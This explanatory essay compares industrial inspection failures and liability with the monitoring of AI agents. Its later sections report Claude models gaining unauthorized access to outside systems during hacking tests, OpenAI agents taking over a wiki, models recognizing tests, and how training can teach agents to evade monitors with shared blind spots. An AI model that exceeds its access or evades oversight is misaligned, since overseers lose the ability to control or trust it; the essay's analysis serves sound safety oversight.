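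Whether a claimant can collect a judgment often depends on the defendant's insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The forms define generative AI as a trained model that can create content or "responses", and an insurer could argue that a thickness report is a response. The vendor would have a good reply, since its software measures and classifies but does not write anything. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, for policies including those that cover professional errors, which applies to claims arising from any use of AI. An inspection contractor with that exclusion might have no cover for claims over the elbow, even if the inspector was also careless.

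Reed Smith advises companies to check their insurance policies against the new directive before it applies. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. A vendor with ten employees, unlimited liability to injured people and an AI exclusion in its insurance would probably go bankrupt after the first large fire. In Germany, the neighbor would then depend on the refinery for compensation. An American neighbor in a state where each defendant owes only its own share of the damages could lose the vendor's share.

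### The name on the report

The inspector signed an incorrect report and could have opened the scan that showed the patch. Lawyers for the vendor, the contractor and the refinery could all blame the inspector without accusing each other. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

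Prosecutors' handling of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They did charge the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board had blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of its drivers.

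There is a fair case for blaming the person who signs, because a signature is supposed to mean that a qualified person has checked the work, and it would lose its value if nobody could be blamed for signing carelessly. But checking the 1,200 scans at five minutes each would have taken 100 hours. If the contractor allowed only 20 hours, the inspector could not have checked them all, and the managers who set the schedule knew that.

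The main reply is that the refinery cannot hand its duty to anyone else. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court held a driver responsible when her brakes failed, even though she had recently paid a mechanic to overhaul them and had not been careless herself, because the duty to keep them working was hers. A refinery's equipment is much more dangerous than a car, and the refinery has more control over who inspects it. The main US process safety rules also make the employer responsible for maintaining equipment. The neighbor should therefore be able to recover from the refinery even if the contractor or vendor made the mistake.

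The rule gives a contractor's workers less protection than it gives neighbors. In *SeaBright Insurance v. US Airways* (2011), the same court held that a company that hires a contractor generally passes to it the duty to keep the contractor's own workers safe. The scaffolder in California might therefore have no claim against the refinery unless the refinery had hidden a danger or otherwise contributed to the accident. The rule settles only who compensates the neighbor. It does not stop the refinery from seeking reimbursement from the contractor, or a certification body from disciplining the inspector.

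EU law limits the vendor's ability to blame the inspector. Foreseeable use of a product includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a machine user who loses concentration. A vendor that sells software to save time on inspections can easily foresee that inspectors will stop opening unflagged scans.

The inspector would deserve more blame if there had been a specific reason for doubt, such as a note that earlier measurements near that weld were low. What the signature covered also matters. If the report had said that the inspector opened 84 flagged scans out of 1,200, it would have been accurate, and the refinery would have known four years before the fire that nobody had looked at the other 1,116.

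## AI systems as safety monitors: what the industrial record teaches and where it stops applying

The software that misread the imaginary elbow had one narrow task. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can take on less narrowly defined tasks. For example, an operator can show one a photograph of a pump room and ask whether anything looks dangerous. AI developers also use these models to watch other AI systems for harmful behavior. In both uses, the most important figure is the share of real hazards that the monitor fails to flag, which is missing from the published tests of PG&E's Waldo.

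### Missing helmets and false alarms

*Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures from 41 inspection robots that patrol tunnels, power facilities, metal works, coal conveyors and oil and gas plants. People gave each picture one of four safety levels, from Level I for the worst hazards to Level IV for none. The researchers showed 1,250 of the pictures to several general-purpose models and counted how often each model chose the same level as the people.

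Of the 1,250 pictures, 999 showed no hazard, so a program that always answered Level IV (no hazard) would score 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 misjudged more than 30% of those 999 pictures, so it could not have scored above 76% even if it had judged all 251 hazardous pictures correctly. An operator choosing by accuracy would therefore prefer the program that never raises an alarm.

Most of the false alarms came from glare, reflections, shadows and dust. The average robot in the collection had about 55 stops and recorded each one at most twice a day. With 80% of pictures normal and a false-alarm rate of 30%, someone would have to dismiss up to about 26 false alarms per robot per day. Models that reason in steps before answering did better. In the Qwen3-VL family, the reasoning version scored about eight points higher than the ordinary one and raised fewer false alarms. Size mattered less, and some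 small models beat larger ones.

The models also overlooked clear violations, including people using mobile phones and people without safety gloves or helmets. Liu and colleagues link these misses to small or partly hidden objects and too few training examples. Some of these hazards are serious despite being small in the picture. On the researchers' scale for oil and chemical plants, a missing helmet or missing gloves is Level I, the same as an open flame.

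GLM-4.6 also mistook coal-handling areas for oil and chemical plants, which led to errors because the right safety level depends on the site. Smoking is Level I in a chemical plant but Level III in a tunnel, so a model can detect a cigarette and still assign the wrong level. An operator could easily remove most of these errors by putting the robot's location in the prompt.

The robots also recorded heat, sound and gas levels, but the models in the test were given only ordinary photographs. Many of the listed hazards concern workplace safety. A high score would be weak evidence that a model could detect an invisible gas leak, and no evidence that it could find a thin pipe wall. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2, and an operator could measure their miss rates with staged hazards.

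Staged hazards would not show how people react to being watched. A worker who sees the robot coming can put a helmet on, so the pictures may overstate how often workers wear helmets. Unlike corrosion, an AI system can sometimes adapt to the inspector, which makes it harder to monitor than a pipe.

### Models that watch other models

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by running commands, often with nobody following each step. To supervise an agent, developers have a second model read its transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did, and flag anything that looks harmful. A person then reviews the flags. Anomaly detectors in refineries work in broadly the same way, using temperature readings instead of transcripts.

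AI agents do sometimes cause trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests of hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

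Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, much like a pipeline flaw in a section nobody had inspected. Staff discovered the omission only while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Even in a blind test, finding four out of four would show only that the detection rate is at least about 47%, with 95% confidence. This test was not blind, because Anthropic already knew about all four.

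Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and much less because of its safeguards or training. That main reason would weaken as models become more capable.

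The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read an internal version with examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outsiders cannot check that judgment while the examples stay confidential. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own document and did not test the monitors, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

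Some of the gaps are public. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, states that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. One incident left no monitoring record to check, much as the alarm log at Buncefield would have been empty. Anthropic has been filling the gaps, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that this monitoring now covers most internal use of its most advanced agents.

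### What developers disclose about misses

OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehavior in open-ended real use, according to IT Brief UK. The monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI described that test as easier for the monitor.

Anthropic also tests its monitors, and its *Risk Report* (2026) gives about three pages to evaluations of its automated after-the-fact monitoring. Such results need careful reading. Three days after the date of its earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company clarified that its adversarial testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole. A result for one component is like a probability of detection measured for an inspection probe alone, without the analyst who reads its signal.

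The share of activity a monitor covers is easier to measure than the share of harmful behavior it detects. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported METR's estimate that OpenAI's monitoring could reach only 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful behavior in the activity it reads, and harmful behavior is spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity, it would catch between 68% and 85% of the total. The developer could still truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate for the activity the monitor reads.

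A protective layer can also be absent without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such lapse, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions an eleven-month gap in this kind of filter that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Similarly, the high-level switch at Buncefield looked normal while it could not work. Regular testing, the remedy for such a switch, also applies to AI filters. A developer can send a harmless test case through every route each day and check that the filter responds.

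### Blind tests when the subject may recognize a test

The blind tests that nuclear inspectors take carry over fairly well to AI monitors. A developer can plant staged misbehavior among ordinary transcripts, without telling the monitor's designers which ones are staged, and count how many the monitor flags. Staged cases have the same weakness as saw cuts used in place of real cracks in a steel test plate, because a monitor may catch all of them and still miss real misbehavior that looks different. Holding back real incidents for a final test would help, but four are far too few, since supporting a detection rate of 90% takes 29 cases even if the monitor catches every one.

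Testing the watched model is much harder. Engineers put an agent in a staged situation to learn whether it would misbehave in real work. If the agent treats the situation as a test, its good behavior there is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. METR (2026) raised this concern when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The same may be true of some of the other transcripts, because the method for finding such signs can miss them, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its assessment. Qualification tests of ultrasonic software don't have to allow for this problem, because a crack can't recognize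 a test.

Training can also change a monitor's miss rate. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards behavior that scores well. If a flag from the monitor lowers the score, training discourages the behavior the monitor detects but not the behavior it misses. Suppose an agent misbehaves 400 times in a large batch of tasks. The monitor catches 95% of one kind of misbehavior and 20% of another, and each kind accounts for half of the cases. The developer then trains the agent with a penalty for each flag.

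| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easily seen misbehavior | 200 | 20 |
| Hard-to-see misbehavior | 200 | 180 |
| Flags | 230 | 55 |
| Misses | 170 | 145 |
| Monitor's detection rate | 57.5% | 27.5% |

The training halves misbehavior. Flags fall by 76%, which looks like a great success on a dashboard, but misses fall by only 15%. The detection rate measured before training no longer applies, and no one can see the change from the monitor's log alone.

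Anthropic paused its riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks and built a new classifier for them, modified so that training would not reward a model for evading it. Most training resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending human review or a better classifier.

Industrial inspectors have no equivalent of this step. At Refugio, magnetic rust accidentally hid the depth of the corrosion from the tool, and repairing the corrosion that the tool did find would not have made the rest harder to detect. Plants can therefore rely on a tool's qualification for years if the equipment and the flaws stay similar. An AI developer would need to repeat the test with new planted cases after each substantial round of training.

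### Misbehavior has no depth in millimeters

An inspection certificate can give the crack depth below which inspections start to miss cracks, but misbehavior by an AI agent has no comparable scale, because more serious acts are not reliably easier to detect. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's records may leave a shorter and more ordinary-looking transcript than one that clumsily tries to open a forbidden file.

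Developers could still publish a detection rate for each type of behavior. An outsider could test a claim such as "The monitor flagged 58 of 60 planted cases in which an agent contacted an outside computer against instructions." The figure would cover that behavior in that kind of task, and a buyer or regulator could see which types the developer had left out. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI expects some kinds of misbehavior to be easier to detect than others from an agent's reasoning and actions, which is another reason to insist on separate figures.

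A list of types covers only what somebody has thought of. The simulated failures in ethylene oxidation have the same weakness. Corrosion engineers at least know the main ways steel fails, but people have watched AI agents at work for only a few years, and each new model may be able to do things no earlier one could.

False alarms are a bigger problem when monitoring transcripts than in a refinery because incidents are rarer. Four known incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would raise about 48,000 false alarms for those four incidents. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that passed Anthropic's first filter would need about 380 working years, so a second model read them instead. The quality of the whole search therefore depends on the miss rates of both the filter and the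 second model, which nobody has published for real traffic.

### When the monitor resembles the model it watches

Safety layers deserve separate credit only if they fail independently, and monitors for AI agents are unlikely to. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. Two models with the same maker, similar training data and similar methods may well miss the same things, as all eight of Zhang's fault detectors did on a simulated chemical plant. AI monitors also pose a danger that pressure sensors don't. If training has left both models inclined to treat some harmful act as acceptable, the monitor will let that act through.

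The remedy is to measure how often the monitors miss the same cases. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 100 planted cases. If their misses were independent, the combined miss rate would be 1%. The developer should check how many of the first monitor's 10 misses the second one also missed. If it missed seven, it caught only three, and the combined miss rate is 7%. Ten misses are too few for a precise figure, so the developer would need several hundred planted cases to get a useful one.

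A monitor from another company would probably share fewer blind spots, but a developer has obvious reasons not to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. Simpler checks that do not depend on a model's judgment, such as a rule that blocks all outside connections, may be a better second layer, though they have to be switched on. In the four Claude incidents, two layers were missing at once. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is standard for tests of hacking skills.

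### A person with the authority to stop

Longview showed that a correct warning achieves little when nobody has to act on it, and this lesson applies almost unchanged to AI monitors. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of a case in which its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run did not stop for another two and a half hours.

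Two and a half hours is far better than the 17 hours Enbridge took at Marshall, but an agent that issues one command every ten seconds would issue 900 in that time. The delay may have had a good explanation, such as the need to understand what was happening before destroying the evidence. A developer could shorten it by writing down who may stop a run, how long that person has to decide, and what happens by default when the time runs out. Enbridge had a ten-minute limit, but its staff were used to exceeding it, so the stop has to be automatic to help much.

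Automatic stops become more disruptive as false alarms increase, so a developer that runs many agents would soon feel pressure to raise the alarm threshold, as control rooms do. Pausing a run is a less disruptive default than ending it, because a paused agent loses only time. Chemical plants seldom have this option, since stopping a reactor halfway can itself be dangerous.

A fast response does not help until someone notices the problem. In April 2026 an outside tip told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reported that the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks. Word of the Marshall spill also came from outside, from a gas company worker who saw oil in the creek.

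### Who investigates, and who has to report

After a serious accident at a US chemical plant or on a pipeline, the CSB or the NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and both publish what they find. METR does the nearest equivalent for AI, but only with the companies' agreement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In July 2026 METR also set out what outside investigators should ask to examine an AI incident thoroughly, what access they might need and how they should share the results.

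Agreements leave the company in control of what the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason has some force, because details of how a leading model works might help a competitor, whereas publishing Enbridge's excavation thresholds did not help anyone build a more dangerous pipeline. But it supports letting an investigator with legal powers see everything and decide what to withhold, and does not justify leaving that choice to the company under investigation.

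Companies can also be slow to disclose an incident. Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI apparently knew for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before disclosing it.

Three US states have passed laws that set deadlines for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the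 same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Industrial reporting deadlines are shorter. An operator whose release of a hazardous substance kills or seriously injures someone must tell the CSB within eight hours. The larger difference is in what counts as an incident. US pipeline companies must report most spills of five gallons or more, so regulators see many small failures for every spill like the one at Marshall. California's law, as signed in 2025, mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The four Claude intrusions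 caused no reported injuries, so they would probably have qualified only under the deception provision, if at all. A state that wanted to learn from small failures would also have to require reports of near misses.

The state laws also lack a separate body whose main job is to find the causes of incidents. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. This arrangement is closer to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, than to the CSB. A company that fears a penalty may volunteer less information, which is one reason the CSB issues no fines.

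Audits like the ones Illinois will require can look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong, but in industry, audits and up-to-date inspections have not always prevented accidents. PHMSA audited Plains's integrity program two years before the Refugio rupture. The mill at Longview was up to date on more than 720 inspections of its pressure equipment, none of which covered the tank that burst. An auditor who confirms that a developer has a monitor, a written policy and complete records could likewise approve a monitor that misses half of what it should catch. The Swedish approach at Ringhals is a better model. The auditor would bring planted cases that the developer has never seen, run them through the monitor as it operates that week, and publish the number missed.
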